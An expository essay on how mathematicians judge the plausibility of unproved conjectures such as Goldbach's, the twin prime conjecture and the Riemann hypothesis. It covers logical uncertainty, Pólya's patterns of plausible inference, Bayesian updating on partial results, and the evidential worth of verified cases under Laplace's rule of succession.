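# How mathematicians judge unproved conjectures, and whether logical induction formalizes it

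## What it means to give an unproved statement a probability

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that no one has proved or refuted. Only a proof makes it a theorem, but mathematicians are more confident in some conjectures than in others. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). Christian Goldbach proposed it to Leonhard Euler in a letter in 1742, and generations of number theorists have failed to prove it. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood nevertheless wrote in 1922 that there was "no reasonable doubt" about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* quotes that remark and a 1996 survey that describes mathematicians' certainty about the conjecture as complete.

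To give an unproved statement a probability is to express a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It is less clear whether any norms govern such credences. One number theorist might give Goldbach's conjecture 0.99 and another 0.6, and if neither has a proof, it is hard to say whether either is making a mistake. Answers come from the working habits of mathematicians and from formal theories such as logical induction, a 2016 algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. Both assume that it makes sense to give a mathematical statement a probability, which is not obvious.

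### Chance among the primes

In a footnote to *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers*, George Pólya (1959) points out that the irregularity of the primes suggests chance, yet definite rules decide whether any given number is prime, so it is unclear where chance could enter. Euler had complained that tables of primes show no trace of order, although arithmetic supplies rules for continuing the sequence as far as one likes.

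The puzzle would be idle if talk of chance did no work, but it does a good deal. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x (the letter has nothing to do with the circle constant here), so that π(100) = 25. Primes thin out as numbers grow, and the prime number theorem gives the rate: the ratio of π(x) to x/log x tends to 1 as x tends to infinity, where log is the natural logarithm. Legendre and Gauss conjectured this, and Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved it. Read locally, the theorem puts the density of primes near x at about 1/log x, which is one number in 14 around a million. Adding up these local densities gives a better estimate of the total, the logarithmic integral

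Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt / log t.

There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The cruder estimate, x/log x, gives 72,382, and Li(x) gives about 78,627, which is 129 too high. Pólya says that a large integer x has probability 1/log x of being prime, though he admits that this wording of the prime number theorem is not quite precise.

He then offers a comparison with the kinetic theory of gases. In classical mechanics, the way two molecules enter a collision determines exactly how they leave it, yet physicists successfully describe the velocities in a gas by a probability distribution. He writes that determinate single events and a probabilistic theory of the whole seem equally compatible, or equally incompatible, in the two cases, so the analogy may explain the paradox or deepen it.

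The comparison with molecules helps explain why 1/log x is a useful number, since a large collection can have stable statistics even though nothing in it happens by chance. The comparison is weaker for a single case. Someone unsure of a molecule's velocity usually lacks data about where the molecules were and how fast they were moving, while someone unsure whether a given thousand-digit number is prime has all the data but has not done the calculation.

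### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates these two kinds of ignorance with the example of a computer running a known program. Someone may be unsure of the output because a coin toss they did not see determined the input. This is empirical uncertainty, and thinking alone cannot remove it. Someone who does know the input may still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even and they have never worked that out. This is logical uncertainty, because what they already know determines the answer and they could remove the doubt by thinking.

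Standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about a sentence that can be proved or disproved. If A implies B, then B holds whenever A does, so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, a long enough calculation proves it, and a provable sentence follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. So Pr(φ) is at least Pr(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so φ has probability 0. A reasoner who hasn't done the calculation therefore can't give φ the natural probability of 1/10. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already believes every logical consequence of what it believes.

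A logically omniscient reasoner also cannot learn from theorems. The usual rule sets the probability of a hypothesis H after learning E to Pr(H and E) divided by Pr(E). If E is a theorem, Pr(E) is already 1, so the result is just Pr(H). Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and Garrabrant and colleagues recall that they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which puts that distance at 2. An omniscient reasoner would have no reason to do so, because it would have given Zhang's theorem probability 1 before he proved it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. A coherent reasoner who starts from those axioms may give such statements a probability between 0 and 1, but learning a theorem would never change that probability.

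The Dutch book argument is a common justification for the laws of probability. It holds that a person whose credences break the laws will accept a set of bets that each seem fair to that person but together lose money however things turn out. For unproved statements, this argument makes the problem worse. Garrabrant and colleagues report Ellery Eells's 1990 observation that, to guarantee a profit, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor does not. If someone buys or sells a ticket on a false claim about a digit at ten cents on the dollar, a patient opponent can compute the ticket's value in advance, so a bettor would have to be omniscient to be safe from every such opponent.

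### The first proposals to drop omniscience

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good briefly considers the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. He finds it natural, at least for betting, to give this claim a probability of about 1/10, but concedes that his theory, like most others, forces him to reject that judgment. He proposes a small change to one axiom. The original axiom lets equivalent statements replace each other without changing the probability. The new version begins "If you have seen that" the two are equivalent, so a theorem gets probability 1 only once you have proved it. A set of beliefs that contains a contradiction becomes unreasonable when the contradiction is found, whereas under the original axiom it was unreasonable from the start.

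I. J. Good thought that giving probabilities to unproved statements was a practical matter. People who compute the terms of a convergent sequence stop when the last three are close together and assume the limit is nearby. They do this to save time, because they consider the assumption very likely even though they haven't proved it. Chess players similarly save time by relying on judgments they consider likely but haven't proved.

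L. J. Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, published a version of the problem in 1967 that also centres on time. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general and not specific to π. Like Good, he required Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has established that A implies B, and he weakened the Dutch book condition to match.

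These proposals permit a credence of 1/10 in the digit claim but give no reason to prefer it. Under Good's new axiom, someone who has computed nothing may instead give 9/10 to the millionth digit being a 7, so long as the other nine possibilities share the remaining 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the whole approach covers what a reasoner should do after finding a proof but not what to believe before. This gap matters for open conjectures, which have no known proof.

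### What "probably true" could mean

The trouble with 9/10 is easy to name in the case of digits. About one digit in ten is a 7, as far as anyone has looked, and nothing marks out the millionth. This treats a probability as a frequency within a family of similar statements, and Garrabrant and colleagues list it among the things one should want from a good reasoner: where no knowledge bears on a claim, credence should follow the rate at which similar claims are true. (Even here the rate is itself a conjecture. Nobody has proved that sevens make up a tenth of the digits of π.)

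A statement's probability, read as a frequency, depends on the family of cases it is placed in. Among whole numbers near 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about one in 2,300 is prime. Among those ending in 7, the rate rises to one in 921, because primes beyond 5 divide evenly among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, a law that Pólya credits mostly to Dirichlet. Among those ending in 8, the rate is zero. There are principled ways to narrow a family of numbers, but it is much harder to say which family Goldbach's conjecture belongs to. It could be all conjectures about primes, all conjectures that have survived two centuries of attempts, or those that Hardy found beyond reasonable doubt. According to Good, adherents of the frequency view often refuse to apply the word "probability" to events that cannot recur indefinitely, and the truth of a conjecture is not a recurring event.

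Treating a probability as a price avoids the choice of family. Giving Goldbach's conjecture a credence of 0.98 then means regarding 98 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the conjecture is true. I. J. Good recommended betting as a way to sharpen judgment because, he argued, people who had to bet on their opinions would make fewer "certain" predictions. Logical induction also treats probabilities as prices, in its case for shares in sentences.

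Somebody has to decide, though, when a ticket on a mathematical statement pays. In 2000 the publisher Faber and Faber offered a million dollars to anyone who proved Goldbach's conjecture within two years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the publisher thought its money relatively safe. It was betting only that no proof would appear by the deadline, so someone certain that the conjecture was true could comfortably have made the same offer. A bet that a conjecture is true therefore has a different price from a bet that it will be settled soon, and only the bet with a date is sure to be resolved. A price also reports only what somebody believes. If each ticket pays a dollar, rules against sure loss forbid selling tickets on Goldbach's conjecture and on its negation at 40 cents each, but they allow selling one at 40 cents and the other at 60.

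Mathematicians who speak of "the evidence for" a conjecture seem to mean something less personal than a betting price. James Franklin (2016), in *Logical probability and the strength of mathematical conjectures*, takes the phrase literally. He follows John Maynard Keynes in treating probability as a relation between statements, a degree of partial implication. A claim has probability 1 if the evidence implies it and 0 if the evidence contradicts it, and evidence can also support a claim to some degree in between. That degree depends on logic rather than temperament, so on this view two mathematicians with the same evidence and different credences cannot both be right.

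The standard objection concerns the prior, the probability a statement has before the evidence comes in. Measuring how far evidence raises a probability requires a prior, but the usual rule for choosing one, treating possibilities alike when there is no reason to prefer any of them, leads to contradictions. In Good's example, two white billiard balls are in one drawer and a red ball is in another, and somebody opens a drawer and takes out a ball. The chance of red is one in three if the three balls are treated alike, but one in two if the two drawers are. Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* gives three answers: priors are imprecise or carry little weight, so disagreement about them does no harm within limits; logic can be used to distinguish some reasonable priors from unreasonable ones; and people who disagree in real cases usually have different background information.

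The first answer is plausible for a conjecture with a great deal of evidence behind it, but less so for a new one. A more serious worry is that Franklin's reading brings back the assumption of omniscience. If Goldbach's conjecture is in fact a theorem, then any evidence fully implies it, and its logical probability was already 1 when Goldbach proposed it in 1742. Franklin's reading therefore needs some limit on which implications count, presumably those that somebody has worked out, and then the relation no longer looks purely logical. Alexander Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, keeps the idea of support but declines to say whether it obeys the laws of probability. This omission matters little when the question is whether the evidence is good, but it would matter more if somebody wanted a numerical probability.

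### Frege's objection

All of this assumes that evidence short of proof can support a mathematical claim. In *Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Gottlob Frege thought numbers poor ground for ordinary induction, the inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. When a chemist tests a sample of copper, the result can be extended to other samples because the time and place of the test make no difference. But a number's properties depend on its position in the series. Frege borrows examples from Leibniz: an even number divides into two equal parts and an odd one does not, four and nine are squares, and eight is a cube. On this view, because each number has its own character, a claim that holds for every number checked so far is not thereby more likely to hold for the next.

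This argument applies only to one kind of evidence, the list of verified cases, and philosophers still dispute how much it weakens that evidence. It does not apply when a mathematician believes a conjecture because a slightly weaker statement has been proved, a kind of inference for which Pólya tried to write down rules. It also does not imply that ten verified cases and a proof of a neighbouring theorem should be dismissed equally.

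### Three conjectures and the two forms they take

Goldbach's conjecture has a large stock of verified cases. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 71 and 73. There are eight such pairs below 100. Pólya, citing computations by D. H. and Emma Lehmer, gives the count below thirty million as 152,892.

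The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, takes the value zero. It has an equivalent form that needs only the functions above. The prime number theorem guarantees that the error in Li(x) becomes small in proportion to π(x), and it allows the error itself to be very large. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the error stays close to the square root of x. More exactly, there is a constant C such that

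|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x for every x ≥ 2.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, roughly the first half of the digits of Li(x) are correct as an estimate of the number of primes up to x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the error is then less than √x log x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 on, provided the integral defining Li(x) starts at 0, which adds about 1.05 to its value. At x = 1,000,000, the bound is about 550 and the actual error is about 130.

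These statements differ in what a computation could establish about them. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check any given even number, because only finitely many pairs of primes could add up to it. Logicians call universal statements whose cases can each be checked in this way Π₁. One even number that failed the check would refute the conjecture, but no number of successes would prove it. The Riemann hypothesis is also a universal statement of this kind when written with Schoenfeld's constant, because one value of x at which the error exceeds the bound would refute it.

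No finite search for pairs can prove or refute the twin prime conjecture. Any pair it finds might be the last, and if it finds none in a long stretch, the next may lie just beyond. The conjecture therefore can't gain support by surviving tests that could have refuted it, as Goldbach's conjecture does with each new even number checked. A search can still count the pairs and compare the count with a predicted rate, but someone has to supply the prediction first.

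The two forms also differ if the usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to settle the conjectures. Any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would yield a refutation from those axioms, so if they cannot refute the conjecture, it is true. The same inference fails for the twin prime conjecture, because the axioms might be unable to refute it even if there are only finitely many twin primes.

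## Updating on consequences, analogies and partial results: Pólya's patterns

A mathematician who cannot assign a probability to a conjecture can often still tell whether a new result should raise or lower her confidence in it. Pólya tried to turn this ability into rules in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). The first of its two volumes is mostly examples, and the second states the rules, which he called patterns of plausible inference. In the basic pattern, A implies B, and B turns out to be true. Deductive logic permits no conclusion about A from this, but Pólya concludes that A has become more credible.

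The table lists this pattern and four others, where A is the conjecture. Pólya stated only the direction of each change, sometimes with a word for its size. The last column adds the corresponding result from probability theory.

| What one knows beforehand | News | Credence in A | New credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A implies B | B is true | rises | P(A) / P(B) |
| A implies B, and B seemed improbable | B is true | rises a great deal | P(A) / P(B), with P(B) small |
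| B implies A (B is a ground for A) | B is false | falls | (P(A) − P(B)) / (1 − P(B)) |
| A and B cannot both be true (B is a rival of A) | B is false | rises | P(A) / (1 − P(B)) |
| A is analogous to B | B is true | rises somewhat | no formula without further assumptions |

The first two rows come straight from Bayes' theorem,

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B),

where P(A|B) is the credence in A after learning B. If A implies B, then P(B|A) = 1, and the right-hand side reduces to P(A)/P(B). Since P(B) is at most 1, A cannot lose by the news, and it gains more the less one expected B. A consequence that already had a credence of 0.9 multiplies the credence in A by 1.11, while one that had a credence of 0.2 multiplies it by 5.

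For the refuted ground, suppose A has a credence of 0.6 and a stronger statement B, which implies A, has a credence of 0.2. Refuting B removes 0.2 from both A's credence and the total probability, so A falls to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Refuting a rival raises A's credence instead. If A starts at 0.3 and its rival at 0.4, A rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

The basic pattern gives a conjecture no support if P(B) is already 1. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau make this objection in Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* with a railway timetable. On Mondays the trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes. If they do so every day, the fact that they run every 15 minutes today is no evidence that today is Monday. Such consequences are easy to find in mathematics, although Wagenmakers and Gronau suggest they may never come up there. The twin prime conjecture,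 for example, implies that there are infinitely many primes, but Euclid proved this without the conjecture, so it gives the conjecture no support.

In *Is it plausible?*, the number theorist Barry Mazur (2012) gives a subtler example, comparing two ways to test the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has some zeros on the real line that mathematicians fully understand, and the hypothesis places all the others on a single vertical line in the complex plane. One could find one of these other zeros and check that it lies on the line, or pick a point off the line and check that it is not a zero. The hypothesis implies that both tests will be passed. But the zeros are isolated points, so a point picked at random will almost certainly not be a zero, whether the hypothesis is true or false, and P(B) for the second test is practically 1.

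### Euler's sum of the inverse squares

In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, Pólya (1954) describes how Euler came to trust a result he had reached by an unjustified step. Jacques Bernoulli had found the sums of several infinite series but could not find the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Euler computed this sum to seven figures, 1.644934, but he wanted the exact value.

He got it by analogy with polynomials. If a polynomial has constant term 1, one can write it as a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin x is not a polynomial, but it has an expansion that looks like one of infinite degree. Dividing by x gives

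(sin x)/x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

This function is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler applied the rule for polynomials anyway and wrote

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

Multiplying out the right-hand side, the coefficient of x² is −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …). On the left it is −1/6. Setting the two equal and multiplying by π² gives

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6.

Pólya calls the decisive step an outright fallacy in strict logic, because Euler applied a rule about algebraic equations to an equation that is not algebraic. The rule can fail for such equations. For example, eˣ(sin x)/x has the same zeros as (sin x)/x, so the rule would give both functions the same product, which cannot equal both.

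Euler knew that the step was daring, and he went looking for consequences to check. The value π²/6 agreed with his computed sum to the last place. If a wrong formula were equally likely to land anywhere in an interval of length 1, it would match six decimals about once in a million tries, so after this check the sum itself was hardly in doubt. The method was another matter, since it might have worked here by luck. Comparing further coefficients, Euler found that the inverse fourth powers should add up to π⁴/90, and again the numbers agreed. He then applied the method to the equation 1 − sin x = 0 and obtained

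π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …,

a series that Leibniz had already summed. Euler called this a "great confirmation" for a method that some might find unreliable. He went on doubting all the same, computed more decimal places, and eventually found a different proof that his contemporaries accepted as rigorous.

### Learning from what one already knew

According to the formula in the table, Euler's pleasure in the Leibniz series looks like a mistake. He already knew the sum of that series, so P(B) was 1 and deriving it again should not have made his method more credible. Philosophers of science call this the problem of old evidence. David Corfield, who has developed Pólya's ideas in Bayesian terms, addresses it in a note on the wiki nLab by asking what the person has learned.

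His example is a student who derives a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for the flat ring between two circles. The student already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula reproduces it. A correct formula is certain to pass this test, and Corfield puts the chance that the formula is wrong and still passes at 0.1. The total probability of passing is therefore 0.6, and the student's credence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Similarly, Euler learned that his method gave Leibniz's sum, when a bad method could easily have given a different result.

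Sometimes nobody has proved the consequence either. Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3, such as 11, 19 or 27, is a square plus twice a prime. Following Pólya, Mazur explains that Euler became interested in this because it would imply that every whole number is a sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). Euler could not prove the statement about triangular numbers, but he believed it and thought it made his conjecture more plausible. This is reasonable if a false conjecture would have been more likely to imply something he thought absurd. Gauss proved the triangular statement in 1796, but Euler's conjecture was still open when Mazur wrote.

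A logically omniscient reasoner could not learn in any of these ways. In *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, Corfield concludes that a Bayesian account of mathematical reasoning has to give up logical omniscience, and he shows what keeping it would require. If Andrew Wiles's proof is correct, someone who gives a credence of 0.5 to the consistency of the usual axioms of set theory must give Fermat's last theorem at least 0.5, and must have done so before Wiles began his seven years of work on it. The same minimum applies to every other provable statement of that logical form. A logically omniscient mathematician could test the lemmas of a planned proof by checking her own credences, and would never waste time on a false one.

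Like Good and Hacking, Corfield would require credences to respect only the implications a person knows. This seems too lenient, since someone could give a credence of 0.6 to the claim that 91 is prime without trying to multiply 7 by 13. Corfield answers that a separate principle already covers such cases: when money is at stake, it is foolish to bet on something one could settle by pressing a button. Unlike logical omniscience, this principle also applies to easy empirical checks, such as looking at one's socks before betting on their colour.

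### Zhang's theorem as an update

Zhang's 2013 theorem on bounded prime gaps is a modern example of a verified consequence. Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, which would follow from the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2.

Suppose, for illustration, that before 2013 a number theorist gave the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.95 and bounded gaps 0.97. After Zhang's proof of bounded gaps, her credence in twin primes should rise by 0.03 to 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98. A more sceptical colleague who gave them 0.50 and 0.60 should move to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, an increase of 0.33.

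This comparison exaggerates the difference, because someone at 0.95 has little room to rise. The first mathematician's odds in favour rise from 19:1 to 47.5:1, a factor of 2.5, and the second's rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a factor of 5. The factors differ because the two disagreed about how likely bounded gaps would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. The first mathematician's figures imply a probability of 0.4 (0.02 out of 0.05), and the second's imply 0.2. Someone who thought that primes would almost certainly have bounded gaps even if the conjecture were false should hardly become more confident in it after learning of the theorem.

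### Why Pólya refused to use numbers

Pólya would have accepted the direction of both updates but declined to calculate their size. Corfield reports that Pólya considered the direction of a change in credibility impersonal but thought its strength might depend on the person. Two mathematicians with similar training can find a consequence equally plausible and still react differently when somebody proves it, for reasons neither can put into words.

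Pólya also made a mistaken argument from astronomy. In the 1840s, astronomers used Newton's theory of gravitation to predict where an unknown planet should be, and found Neptune there. Pólya took the probability of finding a planet within one degree of the predicted direction to be 1/13,100 if it could be anywhere in the sky, or 1/180 if it had to lie near the plane in which the other planets move. A theory cannot be more probable than a prediction it implies, so Newton's theory must have had a credence of at most 1/180 before the discovery, which is absurd for a theory already so well supported. Pólya took this absurdity as a reason to consider only whether credence rises or falls, without assigning numbers to it.

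The physicist Edwin Jaynes found the error. The figure 1/180 is the probability of the observation on the rival assumption that the planet could be anywhere near that plane. P(B) in Bayes' theorem must also include the possibility that Newton was right. If Newton's theory starts at 0.9, then P(B) is 0.9 plus 0.1 × 1/180, or a little over 0.9, and the discovery raises the theory's probability to about 0.9994. The discovery multiplies the odds by 180, from 9:1 to 1,620:1. According to Jaynes, Pólya saw the mistake and later took an active part in Jaynes's lectures at Stanford.

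Corfield finds the same mistake in Pólya's treatment of Euler's formula, which says that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. An icosahedron fits the formula, with 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 faces. Pólya reckoned that three numbers up to 30 would fit by chance about once in 60 times, and concluded that the icosahedron multiplies the credibility of the formula by about 60. That factor, too, should multiply the odds rather than the probability. It is also too large, because a solid obviously must have at least one and a half times as many edges as it has corners, and the same holds for faces. A rival hypothesis that respects these limits would produce a fit more often. This seems a better reason for caution than the Neptune argument, since the size of an update depends on the rival hypothesis, and mathematicians seldom say which one they have in mind.

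Yet the direction in which evidence moves a credence cannot by itself explain some of the judgments mathematicians make. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in the expansion of a function from the theory of elliptic curves, is one more than 196,883, the smallest dimension (above 1) in which the "monster", a gigantic symmetry group, can act. The two subjects had no known connection, and colleagues told him he was talking nonsense. The next coefficient, 21,493,760, then turned out to be 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, where the first number is the next such dimension of the monster. The following coefficient broke up in the same way, and by then, Corfield writes, a connection was nearly certain. Richard Borcherds later explained it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a connection had a prior credence of one in a billion and that each match multiplied the odds by 10,000. One match would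 raise the credence to 1 in 100,000, two to about 0.09, and three to about 0.999. Since every match raises the credence, only the sizes of the increases can explain why it was reasonable to dismiss the connection after the first match but not after the third.

Rough probabilities are enough for many purposes. Before anyone had proved that squaring the circle is impossible, the French Academy of Sciences refused to read the many papers that claimed to do it. Corfield reconstructs the decision as multiplying the probability that the circle can be squared by the probability that, if it can, an unknown author would have found a correct proof. Both are small, and the Academy didn't need exact values to decide.

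Pólya was also too confident that confirming a consequence of a conjecture always makes the conjecture more credible. Corfield gives a simple counterexample. If a number is divisible by 4, it is even. Suppose someone learns that a number she is looking for is either 2 or 6. She now knows that it is even, but also that it is not divisible by 4. The formula P(A)/P(B) holds only when B is all that one learns, and in practice one usually learns more.

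This happens with partial results. Proving a special case of a conjecture verifies one of its consequences, but Mazur warns that it may leave the conjecture no more plausible, or even less so. The mathematician also learns how the proof works and where it breaks down in general, which may hint that the conjecture fails there. The update on Zhang's theorem above doesn't account for this information. A number theorist who read his proof and saw the method weaken as the distance shrank towards 2 might reasonably gain less confidence than 0.98 or 0.83 suggests. They might gain more if they saw a technique that others could sharpen (within about a year, other mathematicians had reduced the distance from 70 million to 246).

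### How strong is an analogy?

Analogy is the hardest of Pólya's patterns to express as a formula, because "analogous" does not name a logical relation between A and B. Pólya suggested that the strength of an analogy corresponds to one's hope for a common ground, a more general statement H that would imply both A and B. Learning that B is true makes H more credible, which in turn makes A more credible.

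Suppose the common ground H implies both A and B and has a credence of 0.2. Suppose also that if H is false, A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.3. Then A starts at 0.44, and learning B raises it to 0.62. If H has a credence of only 0.02, learning B raises A from 0.31 to 0.34. The hard part is choosing the credence for H, which can be vague when nobody has yet formulated H.

Mathematicians eventually found the common ground behind Euler's product in a general theorem about functions of a complex variable. Before that, they could only list resemblances between (sin x)/x and polynomials. Corfield notes that (sin x)/x never becomes infinite at any finite point and behaves in the same way in both directions, as the polynomials in question do, although unlike them it stays bounded for all real x. Euler's rule fails for (tan x)/x, which becomes infinite at some points, and for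 eˣ, which has no zeros. The theorem makes it easy to pick out the resemblances that matter, but Euler had to guess which ones did.

The Poincaré conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, shows how much stating a common ground can change mathematicians' confidence in a conjecture. John Morgan recalls that experts had no settled view on whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but a consensus formed that both were true. Morgan calls this paradoxical, but Corfield, who quotes him in the nLab note, does not. Probability theory supports Corfield, because Thurston's conjecture implies Poincaré's, and anyone who knows this and gives Thurston's a credence of 0.8 must give Poincaré's at least 0.8. Grigori Perelman later proved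 both conjectures.

### Does explaining something count as evidence?

Thurston's conjecture would also have explained why Poincaré's was true, and Marc Lange thinks that mathematicians give credit for this. Lange (2022), in *Inference to the best explanation as supporting the expansion of mathematicians' ontological commitments*, argues that a mathematical claim gains plausibility when it would, if true, give a good explanation of facts already known. He points out that Pólya's catalogue has no such pattern. His main example is a pair of fractions and the infinite series that long division produces from them:

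1/(1 − x²) = 1 + x² + x⁴ + x⁶ + …

1/(1 + x²) = 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + …

For real x, each series has a finite sum only when x is strictly between −1 and 1. This range is unsurprising for the first series, because its fraction involves division by zero at x = 1. The second fraction causes no trouble at any real number. Two separate proofs can establish that the series share the same range but leave this looking like a coincidence. The complex numbers, which include a square root of −1 called i, explain why they share it. A series of this type that converges for some but not all complex numbers converges inside a circle centered at 0 and diverges outside it. The second fraction involves division by zero at i, which is as far from 0 as 1 is.

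According to Lange, explanations like this helped justify mathematicians in treating complex numbers as seriously as real ones. An argument from explanation does not need a representative sample, whereas an argument from checked cases does. For example, if cheese has vanished from the table on each recent night, that is evidence of a mouse, even if those were the only nights when anyone left cheese out. The idea is controversial, and Michael Dummett wrote in 1994 that mathematics contains no such arguments.

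Bayes' theorem seems to have no place for extra credit for explaining. If two conjectures have the same prior credence and both imply B, then learning B multiplies both credences by 1/P(B), even if only one of the conjectures explains B. Lange also cites William Gasarch on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Gasarch argues that the conjecture would explain why nobody has found a fast method for any of a large class of such problems. But these failures were certain if the conjecture is true and less than certain if it is false, so they are already evidence for it by Pólya's basic pattern. Any further credit for explaining has to be in the prior. Lange's defence of the method is compatible with this, since he says that mathematicians learn from experience what sort of explanation a given sort of fact tends to have.

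Pólya's patterns do not supply priors, and the examples suggest that priors come from knowledge of the particular subject. Corfield observes that Euler's formula for solids had some initial support, because every polygon has as many corners as sides and it was natural to expect another simple relation one dimension up. A number theorist who gave the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.50 before Zhang's theorem was probably relying on predictions of how often twin primes should occur, which Pólya compared with actual counts in 1959.

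## How much verified cases are worth

Tomás Oliveira e Silva and his collaborators spent years looking for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. By April 2012 they had checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi described the computation in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (2014), and Isaac Llorente-Saguer still called it the state of the art in *GoldbachGPU* (2026). It took the equivalent of about 782 years on one processor core, including a second run over the first tenth of the range, according to the project's page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*.

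Goldbach's conjecture has been verified for about 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers. Mathematicians have other reasons to believe it, but how much confidence would these cases justify alone?

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of successes into a probability. Suppose that each case succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of n successes in a row is then the average of pⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the probability of n + m successes by the probability of n gives

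P(the next m cases succeed, given that the first n did) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n = 2 × 10¹⁸ verified cases, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ that the next even number refutes Goldbach's conjecture. The probability that the conjecture survives another 2 × 10¹⁸ cases is only 1/2, and the probability that it holds up to 10²⁰ is 1/25. For all even numbers the formula gives 0, because m, the number of further cases, grows without limit.

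The zero comes from the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly 1. This assumption also violates Gaifman inductivity, the requirement that credence in a true universal statement approach 1 as all its instances are verified. If one instead reserves some credence for the claim that every case succeeds and spreads the rest as Laplace did, n successes multiply the odds on that claim by n + 1. Someone who began with a credence of one in a million would now be at about 0.9999999999995, based on the same record that gave 0 under the original assumption.

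Both calculations also treat the cases as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results does not affect their probability. This is reasonable for cards from a shuffled pack, but numbers come in a fixed order, and later ones may differ systematically from earlier ones. For example, the claim that every even number is below 10²⁰ has passed the same number of tests as Goldbach's conjecture, so Laplace's rule gives both the same chance of passing the next one.

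### Two patterns that broke

The estimate Li(x) has been higher than the prime count π(x) wherever anyone has computed both, apart from a few values of x below 8. The excess tends to grow, from 129 at a million to about 750 at 10⁸, 3,100 at 10¹⁰ and 22 million at 10¹⁸. Littlewood nevertheless proved in 1914 that π(x) is sometimes larger than Li(x) and that the two switch order infinitely often, but his proof gave no example. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ for the first crossing. Jan Büthe has shown that there is no crossing up to 10¹⁹.

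In 1919 Pólya made a conjecture of his own that failed sooner. He counted the prime factors of each number, with repetition, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Among the numbers up to 10, five have an odd count and five an even one (1 has no prime factors, which counts as even). Pólya found that from 2 to 1,500 the numbers with an even count never outnumbered those with an odd count, and he conjectured that they never would. According to Alan Baker's *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere below e⁸³², a number of 362 digits. Two years later Lehman found a counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Tanaka proved that the smallest is 906,150,257.

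Laplace's rule does badly here. After 1,500 successes, it gives the pattern about one chance in 600,000 of lasting as long as it did. After the first failure, it gives almost no chance of another soon afterwards, yet the even kind leads for most of the next 338,000 numbers. The failures cluster because each total counts only one more number than the previous one, so the cases are not exchangeable.

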